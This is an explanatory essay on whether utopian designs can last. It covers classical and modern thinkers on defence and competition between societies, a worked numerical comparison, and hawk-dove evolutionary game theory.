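# Utopian designs and stability: surviving competition, and the ends-and-means objection

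## What is a utopian design, and in what ways can it fail?

A utopia is an imagined society in which laws, government and customs work together for the good of everyone in it. The word dates from 1516, when the English lawyer and statesman Thomas More published a Latin book about a fictional island in the New World. Writers have since used it for any ideal society, whether they admire the ideal or mock it. Some utopias exist only in stories, but a utopian design is a plan that its author hopes somebody will carry out. It describes the institutions of a society intended to be far better than any existing one, such as how people should own property, make decisions or divide work. Of the many objections critics have raised to such designs, two can stand even if life in the finished society would be excellent. The society might not survive among its neighbours, and people might do terrible things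 to bring it about.

### Satire, design and blueprint

More formed the name "Utopia" from the Greek *topos*, place, and a prefix that English speakers can hear as either *ou*, not, or *eu*, good. His Latin name for the island was Nusquama, which Thomas More Studies (2023) translates as "Nowhereness". According to the SF Encyclopedia's *More, Sir Thomas*, the "good place" meaning becomes explicit only in a verse that accompanied the text, *A Short Meter of Utopia*. The verse is attributed to Anemolius, an invented poet whose name comes from the Greek for "windy". It is written in the island's voice, and the island claims "Eutopie" as its rightful name and boasts of outdoing Plato, who only sketched his city in words, while Utopia has carried out the plan with real laws and real men.

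Hollandbeck (2026), in *In a Word*, calls More's *Utopia* a satirical story. The book's full title, which begins *Concerning the Best State of a Commonwealth*, ends by promising a work "no less beneficial than entertaining", which leaves open how seriously More meant it. His intent matters because satires and proposals are judged by different standards. A satire succeeds if it helps readers see their own country more clearly, even if the island it describes would run short of grain, but that shortage would be a serious objection to a proposal to build the island.

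Designs also differ in how much they specify in advance. Karl Marx's formula for communism, that each should give according to ability and receive according to need, is more a principle than a design, because it leaves out the institutions that would put it into effect. In 1981, the political theorist Joseph Carens described a society with what looks like an ordinary capitalist market, except that the tax system redistributes income until everyone has the same, and people keep working hard because they accept a duty to serve others. His design specifies the main institutions but leaves most of daily life open. B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* is much more specific. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* quotes a summary of it in which members work four hours a day on average, earn points that buy extra leisure by taking on unpopular jobs, raise children communally, and treat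 personal thanks as taboo. A blueprint is a design that fixes the final state in this much detail before anyone has begun. The philosopher Robert Nozick's framework for utopia is at the opposite extreme, with many voluntary communities each trying their own ideal.

### Would it be good, would it last, and can people get there?

Two people can argue for a long time about an ideal society without noticing that one doubts it would be good and the other doubts it would work. In *Compass Points* (2019), an essay that first appeared in 2006, the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright separated these questions by judging proposals on their desirability, viability and achievability.

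Desirability is whether the society would be worth having if it existed. A designer cannot assume that other people would want to live in it. Karnofsky, who writes about humanity's long-run prospects, collected utopian descriptions, added some of his own, and showed them to several hundred survey respondents. No description averaged as high as 4 on a five-point scale. He thinks detailed pictures of a perfect world tend to strike readers as dull, uniform and alien, but he does not conclude that a far better world is impossible.

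A utopian design is viable, in Wright's sense, if its institutions would keep producing the benefits they were proposed for. In his presidential address to the American Sociological Association, *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias*, Wright (2012) put the question this way: if people could create the alternative, "would we be able to stay there"? His example of failure is central planning. Socialists expected a rational plan to improve on the anarchy of the market, but when governments put the idea into practice, its unintended consequences defeated its purpose. Viability can also depend on the society in which a design is tried. Wright thought that a generous unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no work requirement, might be viable in a country with a strong work ethic and sense of collective obligation, but fail in an atomised consumer society.

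A design is achievable if people can get from the present society to the new one. Wright thought this was nearly impossible to judge more than a few years ahead, so he wanted people to study viability first. His second reason was that beliefs about what is possible partly determine what is possible. People will not mobilise for a society they consider unrealistic, so good evidence that it would work can make it achievable.

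Pablo Gilabert, in *Justice and Feasibility* (2017), adds that feasibility is often a matter of degree. Logic and the laws of nature are hard constraints, which rule a goal out. Economic, political and cultural obstacles are soft constraints, which lower the odds of success but which people can sometimes change over time. In his example, union organisers have a better chance where the political culture is one of solidarity than where competitive individualism is rampant, though they might succeed in either place. A claim that a design is impossible may therefore mean only that it can't be achieved yet, or that it probably won't work.

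The philosopher G. A. Cohen also splits feasibility in two, starting from the example of a camping trip. In *The socialist's guide to camping* (2009), he imagines friends who pool their pots, canoes and fishing rods and share the work. When Sylvia finds an apple tree and will share the apples only in return for less work, more room in the tent or extra bacon, the others are revolted that she treats the tree as hers. Cohen thinks most people would want to run a camping trip by pooling and sharing, but he warns that a trip is too special a case to show that a whole society could run that way. *Why Not Socialism?* (2010), the book that includes this piece, calls a society accessible if people can reach it from where they are, with their present burdens. It is stable if it would work and keep working once they had it, which depends largely on whether living in it would strengthen or weaken the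 attitudes it needs. Cohen worried mostly about how a socialist economy would work, arguing that economists know how to run an economy on selfishness but nobody yet knows how to run one on generosity.

Cohen's accessibility is close to Wright's achievability, and his stability to Wright's viability. But Wright asks about achievability only for proposals that have already passed as viable, while Daniel Guillery, in *The concept of feasibility and its role in moral and political philosophy*, treats Cohen's two conditions as separate. Human nature might prevent people from ever reaching anarchism, a society without a state, yet be compatible with anarchism if they were already there. It is easier to picture the reverse case, in which people reach a society but cannot keep it. Guillery reports a disagreement over whether they have then achieved anything. Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith hold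 that reaching something one cannot maintain hardly seems like reaching it. David Wiens replies that it is feasible to balance a spinning top on its point, even though the top will fall. The disagreement is partly about the word "feasible", but much of the argument over short-lived utopias also depends on whether reaching a society counts as an achievement if the society cannot last.

### How a good society can end

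Suppose six hundred people settle an island. They own the land and boats in common, govern themselves through an assembly, share the catch according to need, and keep no weapons. Suppose also that life there is very good. They have already arrived, so accessibility is no longer in doubt, but the design could still fail in other ways.

A utopian society can fail without any outside interference. Suppose one is founded on an island, with an assembly and a shared storehouse. The founders' children find the assembly tedious and stop going, a few families end up running the storehouse, and eventually they treat it as their own. The society lacks internal stability, which is the ability to keep its members' support and reproduce its institutions.

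The mainland government might instead decide that it wants the harbour and land two hundred soldiers. They conquer the island by the afternoon, even if the islanders are as devoted to their way of life as ever. In this case the island lacks external stability, the ability to survive conquest, pressure and competition from other societies. If the islanders depend on selling fish to the mainland, its government could also pressure them without invading, by closing the market until they accept a garrison.

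A social order can also end without conquest, through defection, absorption, imitation of rivals or slower growth. This is called replacement. The young may begin to leave the island for high wages on the mainland. If the population shrinks by 3 per cent a year, fewer than three hundred people remain after 23 years, most of them old. Or everyone may stay while the island slowly copies its neighbour. The assembly votes to pay skilled skippers more, because mainland crews with paid skippers catch more fish. A few years later it lets the skippers own their boats, and later still it allows the sale of land. The founders' grandchildren live in the same houses under the same flag, but nothing of the design is left. The island may also fall behind economically. A mainland economy that grows at 2 per cent a year is about seven times as large after a century, and if the island's has not grown, its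 neighbour can by then easily buy up the harbour. The order that follows replacement or conquest is called the successor society.

Internal and external stability overlap more than their definitions suggest. When the young leave, the commune has lost its members' support, which looks like an internal failure. But they leave because there is a mainland to go to. If no other coast were in reach, the same people might have stayed and been content. The islanders could also keep them by burning the boats, which would preserve the commune but make it a worse place to live.

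Neighbours get little attention in the tests above. Wright's account of viability focuses on unintended consequences and "self-destructive dynamics", though his point about surroundings could cover rival states. Cohen mentions that a camping trip has "no competing social groups", but only in a list of its peculiarities, and he goes on to ask whether an economy could run on generosity. A design could satisfy both men on the points they stress and still leave a community unable to resist two hundred soldiers.

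### What stability does and does not mean

A stable society need not be a good one. If the soldiers who took the harbour set up a brutal regime, it might last three hundred years, but that would not make it any better. Survival is also not enough to make a design viable in Wright's sense. The Soviet Union planned its economy centrally for about sixty years, yet Wright counts central planning as a failure because it did not deliver what its advocates wanted.

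A stable design can still change. The islanders can swap sails for diesel engines, rewrite the rules for sharing the catch, and let the assembly meet half as often. The design survives as long as common ownership and self-government do. The designer therefore has to say which institutions the society could not lose without becoming a different one, and some cases will be hard to judge. If the islanders look carefully at mainland life, decide they prefer it, and vote to adopt it, their old order has ended, but it is not obvious that anyone has suffered a loss.

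It also matters why a society holds together. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls contrasted two ways in which people with deep disagreements can live under common rules. In the first, which he called a modus vivendi, they keep the peace because no group is strong enough to impose its will. Rawls compared this to a treaty between hostile states, each of which would break the terms if it saw an advantage. His historical example was Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, when each side accepted toleration only because it lacked the power to suppress the other. In the second, which he called stability for the right reasons, people support the rules because they think them just, and continue to support them even when their own group grows strong enough to overturn them.

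Suppose the island's fishers and farmers share a storehouse only because neither group could seize it from the other. The arrangement may run smoothly for decades, then end when the fishers double in number. If both groups had believed in sharing, the change in numbers would have made no difference. In *Liberal Socialism Is Not Stable for the Right Reasons*, Vallier (2020) argues that a regime combining liberal rights with public ownership of the means of production fails Rawls's demanding standard, although Rawls himself was willing to accept such a regime.

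Allegiance of this kind exists only between the members of a society. It may make the islanders braver, but it does not bind the mainland. A commune whose members support it wholeheartedly may still owe its safety to a balance of force, for example because two mainland powers both want the harbour and neither will let the other have it. If one of those powers collapses, the islanders will be much worse off even though their sense of justice has not changed.

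### The two objections

One objection is that a society fails as a lasting utopia if its neighbours soon conquer or replace it, however good life was inside it. A utopian design is therefore incomplete if it doesn't plan for the neighbours.

The ends-and-means objection, which the philosopher Karl Popper pressed in the 1940s, is that people who plan towards an ideal end will excuse means that are wrong in themselves, such as violence and deceit. Those means then spoil the end, because the new society begins with the people who used them and the habits and institutions they built in doing so.

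## Why should an ideal society have to survive its neighbours?

In the fourth century BC, Aristotle reviewed earlier Greek proposals for ideal constitutions in his *Politics* and complained that two of them failed to account for neighbouring states. One was in the *Laws*, a late dialogue by his teacher Plato in which three old men plan a new colony. The usual advice was that a lawgiver should consider the population and the country. Aristotle added the surrounding countries, because a city does not live in isolation and needs an army that can fight its neighbours. Even if people doubt that a life of action is best, he argued, their city still needs to be formidable to its enemies.

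This is a little unfair to Plato. Before choosing 5,040 households, the man who designs the colony says that nobody can settle the number of citizens without considering the neighbouring states. The colonists must be able to resist their neighbours' injustice and to help those neighbours when others wrong them.

The charge fits Phaleas of Chalcedon better. Phaleas wanted all citizens to own equal amounts of land, and he proposed to level existing estates by having the rich give dowries but not receive them, and the poor receive them but not give them. Aristotle doubted that this would stop people quarrelling, because their desires would stay unequal. He also objected that Phaleas had planned almost entirely for life inside the city and had "said not a word" about war, for which a government has to prepare.

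Aristotle argued that even the amount of property citizens should own depends on their city's neighbours. Citizens who own too little can't sustain a war against a city of their own size, while those who own a great deal and defend it badly tempt a stronger one. He thought a city's surplus wealth should give a more powerful neighbour no extra reason to attack. His example was Eubulus, who held the town of Atarneus when Autophradates was about to besiege it. Eubulus told him to work out how long the siege would take and what it would cost, and offered to leave at once for less. Autophradates gave up the siege.

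Suppose a siege would cost 1,000 gold pieces and the town is worth 800 to whoever takes it. An attacker who weighs cost against gain stays at home. If the town's worth rises to 1,500 and its people build no new walls, the same attacker sets out. The townspeople can therefore protect themselves by staying poor or by making a siege more expensive. Aristotle thought wealth an advantage, so he did not want them to stay poor for its own sake. But his rule only deters neighbours who make this calculation. Someone who attacks out of fear or revenge may be willing to lose money.

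### Plato's boxer and More's bounties

Plato had given his own answer in an earlier dialogue, *The Republic*. The guardians who rule and defend his ideal city may not own gold or silver, and a character called Adeimantus asks how such a city could fight a rich and powerful enemy. Socrates admits that it would be difficult to fight one such enemy, but says it would be easier to fight two.

Socrates gives two reasons why the guardians could defeat two rich cities. First, the guardians are trained fighters and their opponents are not. He compares them to a skilled boxer, who could beat two stout gentlemen who had never boxed by retreating and hitting whichever of them reached him first, repeatedly under a hot sun. Second, the guardians can send envoys to one of the cities and offer it all the plunder in return for its help, since their own law forbids them gold. Socrates expects the city to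 accept, because nobody would choose to fight "lean wiry dogs" when they could join the dogs against fat sheep.

Adeimantus objects that a single state might gather the wealth of many, leaving no second city to bribe. Socrates replies that every other state contains two warring cities, one of the rich and one of the poor, so the guardians can always offer one side the property and power of the other. He concludes that, on these terms, even a city with a thousand defenders would be the greatest of states.

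Socrates' clever answer turns poverty into a military asset, but it makes the city depend on its enemies' quarrels, over which it has little control. An ally that takes all the plunder also grows richer, and may become the single rich enemy that Socrates admitted would be hard to fight. He also assumes that rich cities send rich men to fight, when they could hire poor ones.

The Utopians of More's *Utopia* do this. They use foreign mercenaries for much of their fighting, though geography already protects them well. Their founder, Utopus, conquered the country when it was still part of the mainland, then had a channel fifteen miles long dug to cut it off. The coast is so well fortified that a few men could stop a large army from landing. When the Utopians declare war, their agents secretly post notices all over the enemy's country at the same time, promising a great reward to anyone who kills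 the prince and smaller ones for killing his chief supporters. They pay double for a man brought in alive. More's narrator says they wage war this way out of a just care for their own security, with little desire for glory.

Thomas More clearly took Utopia's neighbours into account. His Utopians stay safe partly by paying for treachery and assassination in other countries, and a reader who admires their life at home has to decide whether the assassinations are part of the design or meant to mock it.

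### Small and happy, or large and safe

Preparing for defence can also cause conflict inside a city. In *Discourses on the first Ten (Books) of Titus Livius*, the Florentine writer Niccolò Machiavelli asked whether Rome could have avoided the long conflict between its nobles and its common people. Sparta and Venice had avoided such conflict for centuries, Sparta by keeping its population small and shutting out foreigners, and Venice by not using its common people in war. Rome armed its common people and welcomed newcomers, which gave the people both the strength and the opportunity to make trouble. Machiavelli concluded that a more peaceful Rome would also have been weaker, because these same people filled its armies.

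A founder therefore has to choose between copying Rome, which allows the republic to expand but brings turmoil, and copying Sparta or Venice, which helps it last within its own borders. Machiavelli thought that people attack a republic either because they want to rule it or because they fear that it will rule them. To deter would-be conquerors, a republic that does not seek to expand should sit in a naturally strong place and be powerful enough that nobody expects to crush it quickly. It should also reassure its neighbours by not being powerful enough to frighten them and by forbidding expansion in its laws. He believed that a city that could keep this balance would enjoy the best political life there is.

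Machiavelli did not think any republic could stay small forever, because human affairs never stand still and necessity eventually drives it to expand. Expansion is fatal to a republic designed to stay small. Sparta subdued nearly all of Greece, then lost everything after Thebes rebelled. Venice took a large part of Italy and lost it in a single battle. Even if a republic enjoyed permanent peace, idleness would leave its citizens soft or divided. He therefore advised founders to follow Rome and build a republic that could expand.

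Machiavelli's own examples fit this advice badly. A chapter earlier, he concedes that freedom lasted longer in Sparta and Venice than in Rome, where it was eventually destroyed by the conflict he recommends tolerating. Venice survived its great defeat and was still independent when he wrote. If the aim is a good society that lasts, Sparta and Venice, which were built to last, did better than Rome, which was designed to expand. Machiavelli preferred Rome because he thought that a founder who cannot find a middle course should choose the more honourable one, which for him meant greatness.

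In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French jurist Montesquieu put the dilemma in terms of size. In a small republic, every citizen can see the public good and feel that it is within reach, but foreign armies destroy such republics. In a large one, people sacrifice the public good to a thousand private interests, and the republic destroys itself through internal vice. He added in Book Nine that this happens to democracies and aristocracies alike, whether they are good or bad, so better laws would not save a small republic.

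Montesquieu's remedy was the federal republic, a "society of societies" in which several small states agree to form a larger one. Together the members can defend themselves as strongly as a monarchy, while each still governs itself as a republic. They also protect one another from tyrants. A man who became too powerful in one state would alarm the rest, and if he seized part of the federation, the states that were still free could fight him with forces he did not control. Montesquieu reported that Europeans regarded Holland, Germany and the Swiss leagues as eternal republics. Within fifty years of his book, French armies overturned the Dutch republic in 1795 and the Swiss confederation in 1798. Federation may have helped both last as long as they did, but it did not make them safe from a much larger neighbour.

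The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Idea of a Perfect Commonwealth*, agreed that a small commonwealth is the happiest government "within itself" and that a great force from outside may subdue it. He dismissed the ideal states of Plato and More as imaginary because they required people to behave much better than they do. His own plan was for a country the size of Great Britain and Ireland, divided into 100 counties of 100 parishes each. The property owners of each parish would elect one representative. The 10,000 representatives would make the laws, but they would meet in their own counties so they could never form a single excitable crowd. A senate of 100 would decide on war, peace and alliances. Hume wanted a Swiss-style militia for defence, with 20,000 men spending six weeks in camp every summer.

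Hume called each county "a kind of republic", but his plan is less federal than Montesquieu's because the senate, or any other county, could annul a county's by-laws. He also removed the veto that each Dutch province and town held over alliances and war, and he wanted the senate to be free to act abroad, since it could not otherwise act in secret. The difficulty with federation as a remedy is that the union may be too slow to protect any of its members if each can refuse to fight, but without that right the small republics have handed over one of the most important decisions a society makes.

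Montesquieu expected large republics to decay from within. Hume thought they were harder to found than city republics but easier to keep stable, because intrigue and passion do not spread easily between distant places. If Hume is right, large republics face fewer internal dangers than Montesquieu supposed, and there is less need for a federation of small states.

Opponents of the proposed American constitution later quoted Montesquieu's praise of small republics. In *Federalist No 9* (Teaching American History), Alexander Hamilton replied that almost every American state was already far larger than the territories Montesquieu had in mind, and he adopted Montesquieu's confederate republic as a way for self-governing people to withstand foreign attack. Hamilton thereby defended the union but gave up on the small republic, since the member states were no longer small. Wolfe (1977), in *The Confederate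 Republic in Montesquieu*, leaned towards thinking that Montesquieu's scheme is impracticable.

By the twentieth century some writers had concluded that a utopia would have to cover the whole world. In *A Modern Utopia*, Wells (1905) gave his utopia an entire planet because he thought an island or a mountain valley no longer offered enough isolation. A world state has no neighbours to threaten it, but its people have nowhere to go if it turns bad, and no foreign example of how things could be different.

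### Three versions of the objection

All these writers took defence seriously, but it is less clear why a good society would be flawed if it couldn't defend itself. A critic might think that a utopia must last by definition, that a short-lived good society adds little value, or that a design without defence is incomplete.

The claim that a utopia must last by definition is weak. If it has to last forever, there can never be one. Hume remarked that the world itself is probably not immortal, and that a plague might leave even a perfect government too weak to resist its neighbours. It was enough for him that his commonwealth would flourish "for many ages". A critic who accepts a finite span has to say how long is long enough, and the word "utopia" doesn't specify a length. Even an agreed definition would settle little, because someone who refuses to call a twenty-year paradise a utopia can still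 ask whether its founders were right to build it.

A better argument is that if the members of a society know it is insecure, life there is already worse, long before anyone invades. People who expect soldiers next spring don't plant olive trees, and they worry about what will happen to their children. Security is therefore one of the things a good society provides. But this argument depends on what the members know, since islanders who never suspected a threat from the mainland would lose nothing until the invaders arrived.

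Aristotle complained that Phaleas's plan was incomplete. He let designers assume anything that wasn't impossible, and he applied this test to the *Laws*, where he thought that 5,000 idle citizens, with their households and servants, would need a territory as large as Babylon. Peaceful neighbours are possible, so Phaleas could have replied that he was assuming them. His design would then have been conditional, good for places that nobody wants to attack. Such a design can be respectable. Wright's basic income was also conditional, since he thought it depended on the local work ethic. But the designer has to state the condition, or readers can't tell whether the plan suits their country.

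An incomplete plan can also be completed. Phaleas could have added a militia and kept his equal estates. The objection becomes serious when adding the missing part would make the rest worse. If the unarmed island commune of six hundred people needs sixty full-time guards, it loses a tenth of its people's ordinary work and creates an armed group that could one day take over the storehouse. The commune might still be better off with the guards, but we should then judge it with them included, and it may be less attractive than the original.

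Designers can give survival too much weight. Early in Plato's *Laws*, a Cretan named Clinias says that every state is by nature in an undeclared war with every other. He argues that no possession or institution has any value without victory, because the winners take everything. He believes that the lawgiver of Crete designed all its customs for war, including the common meals. An Athenian replies that a true lawgiver makes laws about war for the sake of peace, not the reverse. Doing the reverse, he says, is like thinking that a body is at its best when it is sick and full of medicine, without considering a body that needs none. Clinias was right that a conquered city may lose everything it cares about, but a city that cared only about avoiding conquest would have little to defend.

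### Twenty excellent years or two hundred decent ones

A numerical example is the easiest way to examine the claim that a short-lived society adds little value. Suppose someone could score how good life is in a society each year. Society A scores 100 a year and lasts 20 years, while Society B scores 60 a year and lasts 200. Over 200 years, A's scores add up to 2,000 and B's to 12,000, so B looks six times as good.

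But this treats the 180 years after A's fall as worth nothing. That would be right if everyone had died and nobody else had moved in. More often, people go on living there under a successor society, and those years count too.

| What happens over 200 years | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A, then nothing of value | 100 × 20 | 2,000 |
| A, then a successor worth 10 a year | 2,000 + 10 × 180 | 3,800 |
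| B throughout | 60 × 200 | 12,000 |
| A, then a successor worth 90 a year | 2,000 + 90 × 180 | 18,200 |

Which path is better depends on A's successor. With a good successor, A's path produces over 6,000 more than B's, and with a bad one it produces less than a third as much. The two paths are equal when A's successor is worth about 56 a year. A's founders therefore need to leave behind a successor nearly as good as B, though it need not be as good as A.

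A longer period does not change this tipping point if A and B eventually give way to the same kind of society. Over 1,000 years, the paths still differ only in the first 200. If they lead to different kinds of society, the later years can outweigh the earlier difference. A gap of 13 a year between the two successors over the 800 years after B ends comes to 10,400, which is more than the original difference of 10,000 between A and B.

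The same method can show when defence is worthwhile. Suppose that keeping an army lowers A's value by 10 a year, to 90, but doubles its life to 40 years. If the successor is worth 10 a year, the army raises the 200-year total from 3,800 to 5,200. If the successor is worth 90, the total falls slightly, from 18,200 to 18,000, because the army lowers A's value only to delay a successor that is no worse than A with an army. Aristotle's demand for an army is therefore most persuasive where the likely conqueror is worst.

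The table also leaves out the harm of the conquest itself. Montesquieu noted that in earlier times a conquered city lost its property as well as its self-government. If the conquest of A did damage worth 3,000 on the same scale, the total for the path with the bad successor would fall from 3,800 to 800, and the total for A without any successor would fall to minus 1,000. A rich, helpless society next to a brutal power could do its members more harm than good over the whole period, even if every year before the invasion was excellent.

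Nobody can measure any of these quantities, and I chose the figures only to make the structure visible.

Adding up the years also assumes that a good year counts the same whenever it falls, and that enough decent years can outweigh a few superb ones. Someone who cares most about how good a society is at its best could reject the second assumption and still prefer A. The total leaves out any influence a society has after it is gone. Machiavelli, for example, drew lessons from Sparta many centuries after its fall.

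### When the end of a society is not a failure

A good society has value even if it doesn't last. If six hundred people live well for twenty years, an invasion in the twenty-first does not make those years any worse, and a child who grew up on the island still had a happy childhood. This is consistent with the arithmetic, in which A's 2,000 appears in every version of its path.

The strength of the reply depends on what else the founders could have done. If they could have built B, they gave up a great deal by ignoring duration. But if their only alternative was ordinary life at 40 a year, and ordinary life would return after A fell, then A gained them 60 a year for twenty years, or 1,200 in all. In that case the experiment was worth making unless the fall did more harm than that.

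Defeat is also poor evidence that a society was unjust. Later in the *Laws*, a Spartan defends his city's ban on drinking parties by saying that Spartans rout all the hard-drinking nations in battle. The Athenian answers that victory and defeat are a questionable test of whether an institution is good, because larger states beat smaller ones. The Syracusans, for example, had subjugated the Locrians, reputedly the best-governed people in that part of the world, and the Athenians had done the same to the people of Ceos.

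This seems right. The fall of Locri shows that Syracuse was stronger, and the blame for an unjust conquest belongs to the conqueror. If a city instead kept losing to rivals of its own size because its citizens would not fight for it, that would be a reason to look harder at how they lived. But a critic can demand external stability without calling the Locrians unjust. The critic can admire their laws and still want to know what the next lawgiver should do about Syracuse.

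Victory can also endanger a society's design. The Athenian observes that it often makes people insolent and fills them with other vices. Hume thought that extensive conquests ruin every free government, and the more perfect ones sooner. He recommended a fundamental law against conquest, though he doubted it would hold, because republics have ambitions as individuals do. A city might therefore defeat all its neighbours and still fail, because it lost its design in the process.

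A society that gives way peacefully to something better has not obviously failed. If the islanders vote to adopt mainland life, and their new society is worth 110 a year where the old one was worth 100, each further year of the commune would have left them 10 worse off. Wells thought of his utopia as a stage on the way to something further, and on that view a designer should want the good life to last but need not worry if the institutions change. The islanders' vote is reassuring because they knew what they were choosing and nobody was forcing them. A vote held after the mainland had closed its market to their fish would be much less reassuring, because competition can peacefully push people into a way of life that none of them would have picked.

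A violent ending does not guarantee a bad successor either. Utopia itself began with a conquest. More's narrator, who admires Utopia and is the only source on the country it replaced, says that the inhabitants were rude and uncivilised until Utopus subdued them, and that they now surpass the rest of mankind. If he is right, the successor was far better than what it replaced. That would not give Utopus a right to invade, because the total good after two hundred years does not determine what anyone may do to the people living there at the start.

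## Does competition between societies select against good ones?

A society designed with its neighbours in mind, as Aristotle advised, may still lose to them. If societies compete for long enough, the gentle ones might disappear, or survive only by becoming like their enemies. In *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), the American writer Andrew Bard Schmookler argued that this process has shaped much of the history of civilisation.

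### The parable of the tribes

If several neighbouring tribes all choose peace, they can all have it. But if one wants to expand while the rest choose peace, Schmookler thinks four things can happen to a peaceful tribe. The aggressor may destroy it and take its land. The aggressor may instead conquer and absorb it, so that the survivors must live and work as their rulers require. The tribe may retreat to a remote place that nobody else wants, leaving its old territory to the aggressor. Or it may stay and defend itself, which means imitating the aggressor's weapons and organisation. In all four cases the aggressor's way of life spreads. One tribe can force all the others to compete for power, but no tribe can end the competition alone.

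In the book's longer treatment, Schmookler says that extermination is most likely when one side is far stronger and wants the land but has no use for the people. His ancient example is Melos, where the Athenians killed the grown men, sold the women and children, and sent five hundred colonists. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, who kept to a rule of peace when invaders arrived in 1835, suffered something similar.

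Absorption can be mild or drastic. The Incas, and the Spanish after them, took tribute from Peruvian villages but left much of village life alone. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the British cleared the central hills for estates, brought in Tamil workers from India, and remade the whole region within a century. Schmookler attributes the difference to the gap in power. A conqueror whose methods are only slightly better can just collect the revenue, while one with much more productive methods gains by imposing them.

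Withdrawal mostly just delays competition. A small band can move into the jungle, but a farming society with cities cannot, and better transport eventually lets outsiders reach the refuge.

### Why imitation is the hardest case

A utopian can hope to avoid destruction and absorption by building better defences. Imitation is harder to avoid because it can result from a successful defence. If matching an enemy requires a society to give up what made it worth defending, "even self-defense becomes a kind of surrender", as Schmookler puts it. One of his examples is Japan, which industrialised after watching European powers divide up the rest of Asia.

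Suppose the six hundred islanders raise an army to match the mainland's two hundred soldiers. The army needs officers, and the officers want to keep their plans secret from the assembly. Each change is reasonable, given the threat. After twenty years nobody has conquered the island, but it has turned into a garrison so gradually that the islanders can't say when it stopped being a commune.

How much the islanders lose depends on where the enemy's strength comes from. If the mainland wins because of better boats, they can copy the boats and keep the assembly, but if it wins because its people obey orders without discussion, copying it would destroy the design. Schmookler allows for both possibilities, and in an authorised excerpt from the book he describes the selection for power as "not hostile to human welfare, simply indifferent". Adequate food and some social order help a society win wars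 and are also good for its people. He adds that antibiotics, fine silks and the idea of liberty can spread because people want them, but he leaves open how much of modernisation people chose and how much they adopted out of fear.

### Hawks, doves and retaliators

Biologists have a more exact way to ask whether peaceful behaviour can survive an aggressor. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) wanted to explain why animals of the same species so often fight within limits. Male snakes of many species, for example, wrestle without using their fangs. The paper defines an evolutionarily stable strategy as, roughly, one that no rare alternative can beat once nearly all of the population follows it.

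More precisely, let E(X, Y) be what strategy X earns against strategy Y. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy J, either E(I, I) is greater than E(J, I), or the two are equal and E(I, J) is greater than E(J, J). The second condition covers newcomers (J) that, while rare, do just as well as the residents (I). The residents must then do better against the newcomers than the newcomers do against each other.

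In the hawk-dove game, two players meet over a prize. Hawks always fight for it. Doves share it with each other but give way to a hawk. Retaliators behave like doves unless someone attacks them, and then they fight like hawks. When two players fight, each has an even chance of winning the prize or being injured. Jones (2008), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, sets out the payoffs in symbols. With a prize of 4 and an injury cost of 6, the average payoffs to the player named on the left are:

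| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against a retaliator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 4 | −1 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Retaliator | −1 | 2 | 2 |

In a population of doves, everyone earns 2. A lone hawk earns 4, so hawks spread. They do not take over completely, because a hawk earns −1 against another hawk, while a dove gives way and earns 0. If there are only hawks and doves, the numbers settle when two-thirds of the population are hawks. Competition has then left both types earning two-thirds of a point, a third of what the doves earned before the first hawk arrived.

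Retaliators can prevent this. They share every prize among themselves and earn 2, while a lone hawk among them earns −1, so hawks cannot spread. This peace depends on everyone being willing to fight back.

### How an armed peace decays

The armed peace is vulnerable because doves can live in it too. Nobody attacks them, so they earn 2, the same as the retaliators, and their numbers can drift upwards by chance. If a share *d* of the population are doves and the rest are retaliators, a lone hawk earns 4*d* − (1 − *d*), or 5*d* − 1. That is more than 2 once doves exceed 60 per cent. At 50 per cent, a hawk would earn only 1.5 and fail. Until the first hawk succeeds, a population close to the threshold looks as peaceful as one made up entirely of retaliators.

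Doves would spread faster if staying ready to fight reduced retaliators' payoffs. Suppose training and weapons reduce each retaliator's payoff by 0.5 per meeting. Retaliators then earn 1.5 among themselves while doves still earn 2, so doves no longer need luck to spread. A society that has lived safely behind its militia for fifty years is similarly tempted to give it up, since the militia costs money every year and appears to do nothing.

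Occasional attacks do not necessarily solve the problem. A dove that meets a hawk gets 0 and a retaliator gets −1, so doves do better than retaliators as long as any hawks are present. Retaliators deter hawks, which protects everyone, but only the retaliators bear the losses from fighting. In one of Jones's simulations, which began with equal numbers of the three types, the retaliators died out and left a mixture of doves and hawks. From a different starting mix, the hawks died out and the population settled at 69 per cent retaliators and 31 per cent doves.

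Maynard Smith and Price simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, including a version of the dove that they called Mouse. Retaliators averaged 29 points against each other and Mouse did equally well among them, while a hawk among them averaged −18.1. Another strategy, the prober-retaliator, attacked occasionally and kept attacking only if its opponent failed to hit back. Once Mouse made up more than 7 per cent of the population, prober-retaliators replaced plain retaliators as the main type. Testing a neighbour's resolve can therefore become advantageous long before being a hawk does.

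Their results also depended on losers being able to retreat unhurt and try again. When a single dangerous move had a 90 per cent chance of causing serious injury, instead of 10 per cent, the hawk strategy became stable because striking first was an advantage. Hawks also did best when retreating was as damaging as a serious injury, as it might be for an animal that fights only one decisive battle in its life. A city that will lose everything if it surrenders is in much the same position, so the model gives less reason to expect restraint between societies than between snakes.

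Decay isn't inevitable, though. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated players who meet repeatedly and can respond to earlier rounds. Cooperation typically collapsed because players who returned good for good and bad for bad drifted into being too lenient. In populations of 1,000 under strong selection, cooperation persisted nearly all the time if between 0.5 and 5 per cent of players switched to a random strategy at each update, because the added variety slowed this drift. In populations of 100, more switching made cooperative periods shorter. The world has about 200 states, which is closer to the smaller population.

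In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by cheating in any single round, but both do better if both cooperate. Tkadlec and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, cite an early result by Boyd and Lorberbaum that no pure strategy, or fixed rule of behaviour, is evolutionarily stable in this game once newcomers can differ from one another.

### How far do societies evolve like animals?

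Natural selection requires that the members of a population differ, that they pass on their differences, and that some differences help them survive or reproduce. Schmookler uses this need for variation to explain why the struggle for power became so important with civilisation. Bands of hunter-gatherers were too much alike for it to matter greatly which of them survived, while civilised societies could differ in almost everything.

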